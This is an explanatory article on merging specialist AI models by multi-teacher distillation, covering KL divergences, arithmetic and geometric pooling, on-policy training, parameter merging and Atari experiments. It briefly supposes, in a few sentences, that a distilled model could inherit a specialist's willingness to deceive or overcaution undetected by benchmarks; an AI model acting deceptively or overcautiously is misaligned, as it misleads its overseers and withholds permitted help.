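# Combining specialist AI models into one by distillation

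## Specialist models and the ways of combining them

Distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Researchers first used it to compress large models into smaller ones. It also works with several teachers at once, so it could be used to combine separately trained copies of a model, each with skills the others lack, back into one.

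A model here means a neural network, which is a fixed program plus a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those numbers at one point in training. A developer can make specialist models by copying one checkpoint and training each copy further in a single domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an increasingly common way to build frontier models and cites DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers who do it.

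Training separate specialists is attractive partly because it makes the work easier to organise. A mathematics run can check final answers, while a software run has to execute code in a sandbox, so the two need different machinery. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOPD* that with separate copies, each team can choose its own settings, and a failed run forces only one domain to start again. Copies might also become different from one another after release. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) passes on a suggestion from Beren Millidge that future agents will learn on the job and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind model" through batch distillation.

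The simplest option is to keep one of the copies and discard the rest, but this loses whatever the others learned. Another is to keep them all and send each request to the right one. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact version of this, in which one shared network has small sets of add-on weights for the different domains and a router selects the ones a task needs. It came within about a point of the separate specialists in search, online retail and instruction following, and fell about five points short in mathematics. Routing is therefore a workable alternative to combining everything into one set of weights, though the operator has to maintain the extra parts and the router has to choose well.

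The operator could also use the specialists as an ensemble, running all of them on every request and averaging their predictions. *USA* (2026), a paper on agents that work across several domains, argues against this because it multiplies the running cost and because generated texts have no meaningful average. One can still average the models' probabilities for the next word, but that also requires running every model. The remaining option is to combine the copies into one model of the original size.

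### What the student copies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The model's policy is the rule that gives these probabilities for any prompt and any text written so far. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Two earlier methods, policy distillation and Distral, worked with the policies of game-playing agents.

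Specialists often get their skills from reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, a checking program or a grader returns a reward, and training makes the choices in attempts with high rewards more likely. The reward is typically one number for a whole attempt, which can run to thousands of tokens. In distillation, a teacher gives the student much more information because it supplies probabilities at every position.

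Those probabilities include the ones for wrong answers, and much of the value of distillation comes from them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of an image classifier given a picture of a BMW. It is very unlikely to mistake the car for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues use as "soft targets" for the student, includes this difference, which the label "BMW" alone omits.

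Often the small probabilities are so small that they barely affect training, and this is the reason for a setting called temperature. If z is the score of an option and T the temperature, the probability of option i is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot (invented numbers). At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 4, they are 77%, 17% and 6%. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn that garbage trucks are more car-like than carrots. Student and teacher both run at the raised temperature during training, and the student returns to 1 afterwards. The higher temperature also shrinks the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that signal by T² when they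 mix soft targets with ordinary labels.

### From ensembles to specialists

The idea of distillation is older than the name. In *Model Compression*, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) observed that the most accurate classifiers of the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, far too large for a search engine or a hearing aid. They compressed such ensembles into single smaller models, usually with little loss of accuracy.

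Hinton and colleagues generalised the method and called it distillation. In a test on handwritten digits, a small student network made 146 errors when it trained on labels alone and 74 when it also trained to match the soft targets of a larger teacher network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number in the network, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, so a teacher can pass on information that the training examples do not show.

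"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a speech-recognition experiment with ten teachers. A single model classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly. Averaging the predictions of ten such models raised accuracy to 61.1%, and one student distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

Those ten teachers had all trained on the same task and data from different random starting points, so they were about equally good on any input and averaging them made sense. With specialists, which model is best depends on the input. On a programming question, the mathematics specialist's answer may be of little use, and averaging would dilute the better one. Hinton and colleagues also made 61 specialists by further training copies of a general image classifier on groups of easily confused categories, such as different kinds of bridge. Using the specialists alongside the generalist raised accuracy from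 25.0% to 26.1%, but the researchers had "not yet shown" that the specialists' knowledge could go back into the one large network.

### Two ways to measure the mismatch

To train a student, one needs a number for how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions. With p for the teacher's probability of a token and q for the student's,

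forward KL = Σ p ln(p / q), and reverse KL = Σ q ln(q / p),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Both are zero when the two models agree exactly. The only difference in what they average is whose probabilities do the weighting, but this matters a good deal. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with a teacher that is torn between A and B and a student that has settled on A:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
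|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.90 | −0.298 | 0.547 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.118 | −0.114 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.018 | 0.046 |
| Total | | | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The totals are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Forward KL is higher because of token B, to which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.49 and the student only 0.05. Forward KL weights this gap by the teacher's probability, so the gap adds a lot to the total. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probability, so it has little effect, and most of the reverse penalty comes from the student's overconfidence in A.

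A different student assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. It gives high probability to both of the teacher's most likely options, but also puts a fifth of its probability on C, which is unlikely under the teacher. The order is now reversed, with a forward KL of 0.15 and a reverse KL of 0.30.

A student that could copy the teacher perfectly would end up the same under either measure, but real students often cannot. Forward KL pushes them to cover everything the teacher might do, at the risk of producing some output the teacher would not. Reverse KL lets them concentrate on one or a few of the teacher's likely options, at the risk of losing the rest. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) found that students trained with reverse KL wrote less varied text, often of better quality, and that the best measure depended on the task. *Entropy-Aware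 On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues) also reports the loss of variety, along with unstable training where the teacher is uncertain.

### Off-policy and on-policy distillation

The developer separately chooses the texts on which the two models' probabilities should match. In off-policy distillation, the texts are fixed in advance and come from a source other than the student, usually the teacher. The student can be trained to match the teacher's probabilities on these texts, or simply to predict the texts themselves, which works even when the developer has no access to the teacher's probabilities.

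A student trained on its teachers' texts is never corrected on its own mistakes. If it makes an error in the third line of a mathematics solution, it has to continue from a line that no teacher wrote, and the training texts contain no example of how to do that. This gap between training and use is called exposure bias. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice will rarely reach.

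Small errors can add up quickly this way. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a worst-case result from imitation learning in which the total error grows with the square of the task's length. As a rough illustration, suppose a student goes wrong at one token in 10,000 and writes answers of 1,000 tokens. Each answer has 0.1 bad tokens on average if the student recovers at once, but about 50 if every token after the first error is also bad.

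In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text. The teacher then computes its own probabilities at each position in a single pass, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. In the chess comparison, the teacher now grades the novice's own moves. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students 4 to 38 times smaller. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation improved results 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems.

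This only helps if the teacher can continue correctly after a mistake the student made, and it may not be able to. Song and Zheng describe experiments in mathematical reasoning where a fixed teacher became less accurate at finishing a solution the more of it the student had already written. The student also has to write passably from the start, or its output won't be worth grading.

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), several specialists serve as teachers, and a routing rule sends each of the student's answers to the specialist for that answer's domain.

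### The rival routes

Some alternatives to distillation from specialists need no teachers. The most direct is joint training, which trains one model on a mixture of tasks from every domain. Ma and colleagues object that the domains' training signals interfere, so improving the model in one domain can make it worse in another, and teams can no longer work independently.

Training on the domains in sequence is simple too, but the model tends to forget earlier ones. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, web search, online retail and instruction following, in that order. The retail stage cut its score on a mathematics competition from 23.33 to 6.04 and its score on a search benchmark from 45.2 to 14.6, about what it had been before the first stage. The instruction-following stage partly restored the scores, to 10.21 and 33.5.

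Parameter merging combines specialists without further training. It takes the difference between each specialist's weights and the shared checkpoint's, multiplies each difference by a chosen factor, and adds the results to the checkpoint. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a difference a "task vector". If one weight is 1.0 in the checkpoint, 1.4 in one specialist and 0.8 in another, and both factors are 0.5, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. *USA* gives the standard explanation for why this can produce a working network, which is that models fine-tuned from a common start tend to lie in one connected region of good solutions, so points between them are often good as well. Specialists that have moved far from the checkpoint are harder to merge.

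### The recovery rate

To compare these routes, researchers ask how much of the specialists' improvement the combined model keeps. The recovery rate is

(combined model − starting model) / (specialists − starting model),

where each term is an average benchmark score and every specialist takes only the tests in its own domain. If the starting model scores 60, the specialists 80 and the combined model 76, the recovery rate is 16/20, or 80%.

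Raw scores can make a method look much better than it is. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the starting model averaged 70.10 and the specialists 73.67, while a plain average of all the models' weights scored 70.96. The weight-averaged model therefore reached 96% of the specialists' score but only 24% of their gain over the starting model.

The percentage also depends on how results are averaged across domains, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Suppose a combined model recovers 16 of the 20 points a specialist gained in one domain and 1 of 2 in another. Liang and colleagues add up the gains first, which gives 17/22, or 77%. Ma and colleagues calculate the rate for each domain and average the rates, which gives 65%. Their method weights the domains equally, so a one-point change in a domain where the specialist barely improved can change the average considerably.

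Joint training can achieve more than 100% of the specialists' gains. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a small test with four specialists, two joint training runs achieved 120% and 116%, because the joint model was trained on the extra data of all four specialists, while each specialist was trained only on its own.

The rate also reflects only what the benchmarks test. Training may have made a specialist more cautious than the starting model, or more willing to deceive. Such general tendencies are dispositions rather than skills, and a combined model could recover 97% of the specialists' gains whether or not it inherited them.

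## What a student learns when its teachers disagree: the mathematics

With one teacher, the student is trained to match that teacher's probabilities. Several teachers often give different probabilities on the same prompt, so the student can't match them all. It learns some kind of average instead, and the choice between forward and reverse KL determines which kind.

### Two kinds of average

Teacher k gives probabilities p_k for the next token, and the developer gives that teacher a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1. The student's probabilities are again q. KL(a ‖ b) means Σ a ln(a / b), so forward KL is KL(p ‖ q) and reverse KL is KL(q ‖ p). We assume for now that the student can produce any probabilities.

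For forward KL, let m = Σ_k w_k p_k, the weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers. Splitting ln(p_k / q) into ln(p_k / m) + ln(m / q) gives

Σ_k w_k KL(p_k ‖ q) = KL(m ‖ q) + Σ_k w_k KL(p_k ‖ m).

The student q appears only in KL(m ‖ q), which is zero when q = m and positive otherwise. The best student therefore reproduces the arithmetic mean m.

For reverse KL, the weighted sum is

Σ_k w_k KL(q ‖ p_k) = Σ_i q(i) [ln q(i) − Σ_k w_k ln p_k(i)],

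where i runs over the tokens. The weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, Π_k p_k(i)^(w_k). These products add up to less than 1 when the teachers disagree, so call their total Z and let g(i) be the product for token i divided by Z. The whole expression then equals

KL(q ‖ g) − ln Z,

as Sun, Zheng and colleagues show in *Distill What You Trust* (2026). Z does not depend on the student, so the best student reproduces g, the normalised geometric mean.

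Statisticians call these averages the linear and logarithmic opinion pools, and *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) cites 1961 work on the linear pool. Distral's central policy, which several game-playing agents share, is an arithmetic average.

In an example with two equally weighted teachers and three possible tokens, Teacher 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and Teacher 2 gives them 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70. The arithmetic mean for A is (0.70 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.355. The geometric means are √(0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.084 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.084 for C. They add up to about 0.457, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the table.

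| Target | A | B | C | Average forward KL | Average reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.355 | 0.290 | 0.355 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Geometric mean | 0.183 | 0.634 | 0.183 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

A student that matches the arithmetic mean will sometimes choose A and sometimes C. A student that matches the geometric mean will usually choose B, which neither teacher ranks first.

Reverse KL normally lets a student settle on one of a teacher's likely options, but here A is likely only under Teacher 1. Because Teacher 2 gives A a probability of only 0.01, a student that always chose A would have an average reverse KL of 2.48, compared with 1.24 for a student that always chose B.

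Whether B is a sensible compromise depends on what the tokens mean. If A and C begin two different valid proofs and B begins a vague remark, the geometric mean is the worse target, but in practice it often does well. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined models while they were running, without distillation, and found that products of probabilities consistently beat averages on their text-generation tasks.

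### How one teacher can veto an option

If any teacher with non-zero weight gives an option zero probability, the geometric mean does too. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a veto, which no teacher has under the arithmetic mean. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the geometric mean of (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.03, 0.97). Their arithmetic mean is about (0.25, 0.75).

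Blocking an option this way is much easier than making one likely, since a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero but can't exceed 1. The effect also depends on the teacher's weight. If a teacher has half the total weight, cutting its probability for an option by a factor of 100 cuts the product by a factor of 10. If it has a tenth of the weight, the same cut reduces the product by a factor of only about 1.6.

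Developers can use the veto deliberately. In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student, but show the teacher a correct solution. The teacher may then favour tokens that only make sense to someone who has seen the answer. Li and colleagues therefore train the student towards a weighted geometric mean of the teacher's and student's probabilities, so that a token needs some support from both. Average accuracy on science questions was 65.1%, compared with 63.4% when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities alone.

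A teacher trained for safety could block harmful text in the same way, but a specialist could also block a good answer in a field it knows little about. The geometric mean can even give a high probability to an option to which every teacher gives a low probability. If the two teachers above had each given B a probability of 0.01 and the other's top option a probability of one in a million, B would have a probability of 0.83 in the geometric mean.

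Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, state that when teachers assign different probabilities to a token, the combined target gives it less than the highest of those probabilities. Their proof works for the arithmetic mean. They state the result for a wider class of rules that includes geometric means, but examples like this one show that it fails for geometric means.

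### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivations work for any list of options, including whole answers. But averaging the probabilities of whole answers gives a different result from averaging at each token.

Suppose Teacher 1 starts an answer with "Let" 90% of the time and Teacher 2 does so 10% of the time. After "Let", Teacher 1 gives "x" a probability of 0.8 and Teacher 2 gives it 0.2. Averaging these two probabilities equally gives 0.5. But in an equal mixture of whole answers, nine in ten of those that start with "Let" come from Teacher 1, so the probability of "x" after "Let" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A student trained to predict the teachers' pooled texts learns this mixture, so in principle it can follow one teacher's approach from start to finish.

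The geometric mean has a similar gap. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", then multiplied the two sets of probabilities to look for people who fit both descriptions. Multiplying at each token gave too much probability to bland completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave more to "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same completions after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the whole-completion method and 0.090 for the token-by-token method.

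On-policy distillation falls between the two. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL to show that the reverse KL between whole answers equals the expected sum of the token-level reverse KLs along the student's own answers. Minimising this loss properly means accounting for how each token affects the loss at later tokens. For example, starting with "a" is a poor choice if the teachers agree on little afterwards. Some developers, including Chang, Wu and colleagues in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), ignore this effect and hold the sampled answers fixed during each update. This shortcut doesn't change the best possible student when each prompt has one teacher, but with several weighted teachers it makes the target the token-by-token geometric mean.

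### When routing avoids the problem

The usual form of MOPD gives one teacher a weight of 1 on each prompt and the others 0. The best student then copies the mathematics specialist on mathematics prompts and the programming specialist on programming prompts, with no averaging. Sun and colleagues compared this routing with equal weighting for three specialists. Equal weights raised the student's overall score from 24.9 to 28.0, and routing raised it to 30.2, close to the specialists' own 30.5.

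Routing avoids averaging only where the domains don't overlap. If one kind of prompt is labeled mathematics 70% of the time and programming 30% of the time, the expected loss is the same as if the two teachers were weighted 0.7 and 0.3 on every such prompt. Under reverse KL, the student therefore learns the geometric mean of the teachers' distributions with those weights.

Some prompts also belong to several domains at once. Sun and colleagues give the example of a task that requires a mathematical derivation, a check in code and an answer in a specified data format. Routing this task to the mathematics specialist avoids a compromise between teachers, but the student then learns the code and formatting from a teacher with no special skill in either. Their method, TrustMOPD, weights the teachers separately at each token.

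Even with no overlap, the specialists can interfere with one another through the student, which has a single set of weights. An update on a programming prompt can therefore change its mathematics answers. The formulas for the best target don't account for this, because they assume that training can adjust the student's probabilities on each prompt independently of the others.

### How errors grow with length

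The case for on-policy training rests partly on a theorem about imitation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that imitates an expert for T steps and receives a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. If the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is the worst-case result that Song and Zheng cite, and in some problems this excess does grow with T².

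If ε is instead the error rate in situations the learner encounters, the bound is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With the earlier figures of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, T²ε is 100. If the expert can always limit the added cost to 5, uTε is 0.5. But if the expert can't recover, u may be as large as T, which would make the bound 100 again.

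Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to achieve a low error rate in the learner's own situations. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels so far. This repeats for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. At least one of the resulting learners has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant. In this bound, ε is the lowest average error that any learner of the same type could have achieved on the situations visited.

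The guarantee assumes that an expert is available throughout and that the loss is bounded and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The simplest version also assumes unlimited samples in each round. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not show that on-policy distillation will reduce a language model's error. The theorem also does not cover several experts, where a student's mistake could lead to a situation that the assigned specialist handles badly but another would handle well.

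T² is also only the worst case for off-policy training. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), learning from a faultless expert's fixed examples can work without an explicit penalty for longer tasks. If the expert is noisy, the number of examples required can grow exponentially with the task's length, while a variant of on-policy distillation keeps the growth polynomial. Language-model teachers make mistakes, so the noisy case is probably more relevant.

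### Limits on what the student can represent

Real students can't produce every possible set of probabilities, so they can only approximate even a single teacher. Song and Zheng describe experiments by Busbridge and colleagues that kept the student's size and training budget fixed. Stronger teachers produced better students up to a point, then worse ones. The experiments used fixed texts, so the pattern may not hold on-policy.

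Specialists that share the student's architecture avoid part of this problem, because the student can reproduce any one of them exactly with the right weights. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* points out that there may be no single set of weights that reproduces every specialist in its own domain.

Flouro and Chadwick prove that a large enough student can match any targets on a finite training set. Their proof requires the student to have far more parameters than the number of training inputs times the vocabulary size. For a million token positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, that means far more than 100 billion parameters. Smaller students might also match the targets, but the proof doesn't cover them. It also covers only the training inputs, so a student could match every teacher on those and still be more cautious or more deceptive than any of them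 on other inputs.

When a model cannot represent its target exactly, longer outputs can increase its error. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, next-token prediction multiplies the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The paper also suggests that no efficient method is likely to do much better. It leaves open whether querying the expert interactively, as on-policy distillation does, could avoid this problem.

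### Distillation as a form of merging

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, show that MOPD and one kind of parameter merging have approximately the same solution if the specialists are close together. At specialist d's own weights, W_d, the student is identical to the teacher and the reverse KL is zero. Since it can't be any lower, its slope there is zero too. For a student with weights θ near W_d, the loss is therefore approximately quadratic:

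½ (θ − W_d)ᵀ F_d (θ − W_d).

F_d is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the specialist's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. If domain d supplies a share s_d of the training, the weighted total is lowest at

θ* = (Σ_d s_d F_d)⁻¹ Σ_d s_d F_d W_d.

Matena and Raffel proposed this average in 2022 and called it Fisher merging. In the earlier merging example, a weight of 1.4 in one specialist and 0.8 in another became 1.1. If their domains have equal shares and the Fisher information is 9 for the first specialist and 1 for the second, the merged weight is (9 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 1.34. This is closer to the value from the specialist whose behaviour depends more on that weight.

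The theorem assumes that all the specialists lie in one region of weight space where the loss is smooth, with a bounded third derivative. The approximation error can grow with the cube of the distance between the student and the furthest specialist, and the theorem doesn't give a distance beyond which the approximation is too inaccurate to use.

The exact merge is also impossible to compute for a large model, because with 3 billion parameters F_d would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries. Liu and colleagues therefore considered only combinations of the specialists' task vectors, and chose the one with the smallest estimated error in its worst domain. With specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, this merge scored 32.5, compared with 30.9 for a student trained with 600 steps of MOPD and 35.7 for the separate specialists. A merge closer to the theorem, which minimised the average error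 over equally weighted domains, scored 31.9.

Further joint distillation reduced the merged model's score to 30.9. Chang and colleagues found the opposite with five specialists that work with images and text. A short run of MOPD raised their merged model's score from 67.6 to 69.8, close to the specialists' 70.9. The theorem can't explain the difference, because any change further distillation makes to an exact Fisher merge comes from the part of the loss that the quadratic approximation leaves out.

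Liu and colleagues also derive a simpler approximation that links merging to the geometric mean. Near the shared checkpoint, a weighted sum of the task vectors changes the model's log-probabilities by the same weighted sum of the specialists' changes. If the coefficients add up to 1, the merged model's probabilities are roughly the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities, so merging should produce a veto effect too. When the researchers multiplied each task vector by 0.75, the approximation accounted for 93.5% of the variance in the merged model's log-probability changes. At 1.5 it accounted for only 55.7%, and the average test score fell to 22.5.

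A low distillation loss does not guarantee good answers either. In Liu and colleagues' joint distillation runs, the code score fell even when the reverse KL from the code specialist stayed below 0.001 nats per token. They attribute the fall to interference in the shared weights. But by the chain rule, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 10,000-token answer, enough for the student's complete answers to differ greatly from the specialist's.

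## Experiments with game-playing agents

In 2015, two research groups used distillation to combine several trained game players into one network. They used games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, because the game score makes it easy to measure how much ability the student keeps. The networks were tiny by current standards, at about 1.7 million parameters per teacher, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each teacher supervised the student only on its own game, a basic design still used in the usual form of MOPD.

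### Policy distillation

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) used deep Q-networks (DQNs) as teachers. A DQN takes the last few screen images and estimates, for each possible action, how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest one.

The researchers trained a separate DQN as the teacher for each game and then froze it. Each teacher played its game with 5% of its actions chosen at random, so that the recordings covered more situations. Each teacher's buffer stored the screen images and Q-values from its last ten hours of play. After each new hour, the student trained on 10,000 small batches from the buffers. The student started as an untrained network, not from a checkpoint shared with the teachers.

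The games shared most of the student's layers, but each game had its own output layer because the games have different sets of actions. The game's identity determined the output layer in both training and testing, so the student never had to infer which game it was playing. This makes the experiment an easier test of combining specialists than one with a language model, which usually has to infer the domain from the prompt.

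Before training, the researchers turned the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax formula from the first section, but they lowered the temperature where Hinton and colleagues had raised it. An Atari agent acts about 15 times a second, so one action rarely matters much and the Q-values are often almost equal. Here is an example with invented Q-values:

| Action | Q-value | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.01 |
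|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.00 | 35% | 88% |
| Right | 1.98 | 34% | 12% |
| Fire | 1.90 | 31% | 0.004% |

At a temperature of 1, a student that matched the teacher perfectly would play almost at random. Of the four values Rusu and colleagues tried, 0.01 worked best. At that temperature, the student learns that "left" is clearly the best action and that "right" is a much better second choice than "fire".

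The training loss was the forward KL from these probabilities to the student's. The researchers compared it with two simpler losses. One was the squared error between the student's Q-values and the teacher's, which is a poor measure of how well the student plays. In the example, a student that swaps the values of "left" and "right" has a total squared error of 0.0008 but picks the wrong action. A student that overestimates all three values by 0.5 has a total squared error of 0.75 but picks the right one.

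The other loss trained the student to copy only the teacher's best action. It ignores differences among the remaining actions, so "right" counts as no better than "fire". This would be harmless with a perfect teacher, but a DQN's ranking of two nearly equal actions may be noise, and the student then learns that ranking as if it were certain.

On Breakout, the student reached 33.9% of its teacher's score when trained with squared error, 77.6% when trained to copy the teacher's best action, and 94.7% when trained with KL divergence. KL divergence was also the best of the three losses on Freeway, Pong and Q\*bert, though on Freeway and Pong all three gave scores within 6% of the teacher's.

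### Ten games in one network

Rusu and colleagues then distilled ten teachers into one network with four times as many parameters as a single teacher. Its scores averaged 89.3% of the teachers'. They had also distilled each teacher into a separate student a quarter of the teacher's size, which lets readers separate the effects of distillation and of combining games. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of the teacher's.

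| Game | One-game student | Ten-game student |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 78.6 | 31.8 |
| Beamrider | 87.1 | 55.2 |
| Breakout | 105.6 | 71.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 102.5 | 89.3 |
| Pong | 100.6 | 99.6 |
| Freeway | 103.5 | 102.9 |
| Riverraid | 109.3 | 106.4 |
| Enduro | 142.5 | 128.9 |
| Q\*bert | 129.6 | 132.9 |
| Seaquest | 142.7 | 154.7 |
| Geometric mean | 108.3 | 89.3 |

The ten-game student did much better than its teachers on Seaquest, Q\*bert and Enduro. But the one-game students did too, so most of this gain probably came from distillation rather than from learning ten games together. Rusu and colleagues suggest that distillation acts as a regulariser, which means it makes a network less likely to fit noise.

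Combining the games lowered the geometric mean score by 19 points, even though the ten-game network had about 16 times as many parameters as each one-game student and trained on more play per game. The loss was mostly in Space Invaders, Beamrider and Breakout. The geometric mean gives these low scores more weight than an ordinary average, which would be 97.3%.

In a smaller test with three games (Freeway, Pong and Q\*bert), the combined agent reached 116.9% of its teachers' scores, mostly because it scored 150.1% on Q\*bert. The statement in the paper's abstract that the combined agent outperforms its teachers refers to this test. A DQN of the same design that trained on all three games jointly, without teachers, reached 83.5%.

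There is no such comparison for ten games. In preliminary runs, a jointly trained DQN did no better than chance on most of them, which Rusu and colleagues attribute to interference between the games, differences in reward size and the general instability of learning Q-values. Distillation avoids much of this because the student's targets are fixed. The targets are also probabilities, so a game with large rewards can't dominate the training. The comparison therefore shows that distillation was better than an unusually fragile kind of joint training. More stable methods of joint training might have done better.

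### Actor-Mimic

*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) also trained one network to match probabilities calculated from several DQNs' Q-values. The student chose the actions during training while the teachers supplied the targets, so this was an early form of on-policy distillation. This worked better than having the teachers choose the actions. The loss was equivalent to forward KL, so on-policy training doesn't have to use reverse KL.

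The student was the same size as one teacher and had a single output layer for all 18 Atari actions. During each game, the researchers blocked the actions it did not use. On eight games, the student's average score late in training ranged from 27.5% of the teacher's on Seaquest to 288% on Atlantis. The geometric mean was 87%, close to policy distillation's result, though the games and test conditions differed.

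The Atlantis figure is misleading, however. That teacher's best score was 541,000, but its average over its last ten tests was only 57,279, so the student was compared with a teacher scoring far below its best. Comparing best scores instead lowers the Atlantis figure to 108% and the geometric mean to 72%.

Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the student did badly at Seaquest because its teacher played the game poorly, and a poor policy may be hard to copy. But in Rusu and colleagues' experiment, Seaquest was the student's best game relative to its teacher. The two experiments differed in network size, temperature and which network played during training, so any of these could explain the different results.

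As a baseline, the researchers trained DQNs on all eight games jointly. These networks often learned a few games, such as Boxing and Enduro, and made little or no progress on others, such as Breakout and Pong. Giving each game its own upper layers hardly helped.

Actor-Mimic can also train the student to match the teachers' internal features. Let h(s) be the activity in the student's last hidden layer when it sees the game state s, and h_i(s) the activity in the same layer of teacher i. A small extra network f_i tries to predict the second from the first, and training reduces

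‖f_i(h(s)) − h_i(s)‖².

If the teacher's layer can be predicted perfectly from the student's, the student's layer contains all the information in the teacher's. The two layers can differ in size and in how they arrange that information. Parisotto and colleagues left the loss term for this prediction out of the eight-game test and used it to study transfer to new games.

For the transfer test, they distilled 13 games into a much larger student. They then replaced its output layer and used the remaining weights to initialize an ordinary DQN for a new game. The table gives average scores after 5 million frames of training on the new game.

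| New game | Random start | Distilled start | Distilled start with feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 202.8 | 308.6 | 172.6 |
| Star Gunner | 1,508 | 4,000 | 36,070 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 | 57,114 | 15,409 |
| Krull | 6,754 | 7,277 | 7,665 |
| Road Runner | 26,639 | 23,391 | 18,099 |
| Gopher | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,028 |
| Robotank | 21.07 | 16.89 | 17.57 |

Breakout and Video Pinball involve keeping a ball in play, as does Pong, one of the 13 original games. Starting from a distilled network slowed learning on Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the experiment. After 10 million frames, the randomly initialized network scored 34.0 and the two distilled ones about 23. Feature matching helped greatly on Star Gunner but removed most of the benefit on Video Pinball, so it isn't a reliable improvement.

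### Distral's objective

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, connected the specialists while they were still learning. Each task has its own policy π_i, and there is one shared policy π_0. All of them train together to maximise

J = Σ_i E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R_i − c_KL ln(π_i / π_0) − c_Ent ln π_i ) ].

The outer sum runs over tasks and the inner one over time steps. E is an average over games played by policy π_i, and γ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. R_i is the reward in task i, and π_i and π_0 are the probabilities that the two policies give to the action taken. The constants c_KL and c_Ent set the strength of the other two terms.

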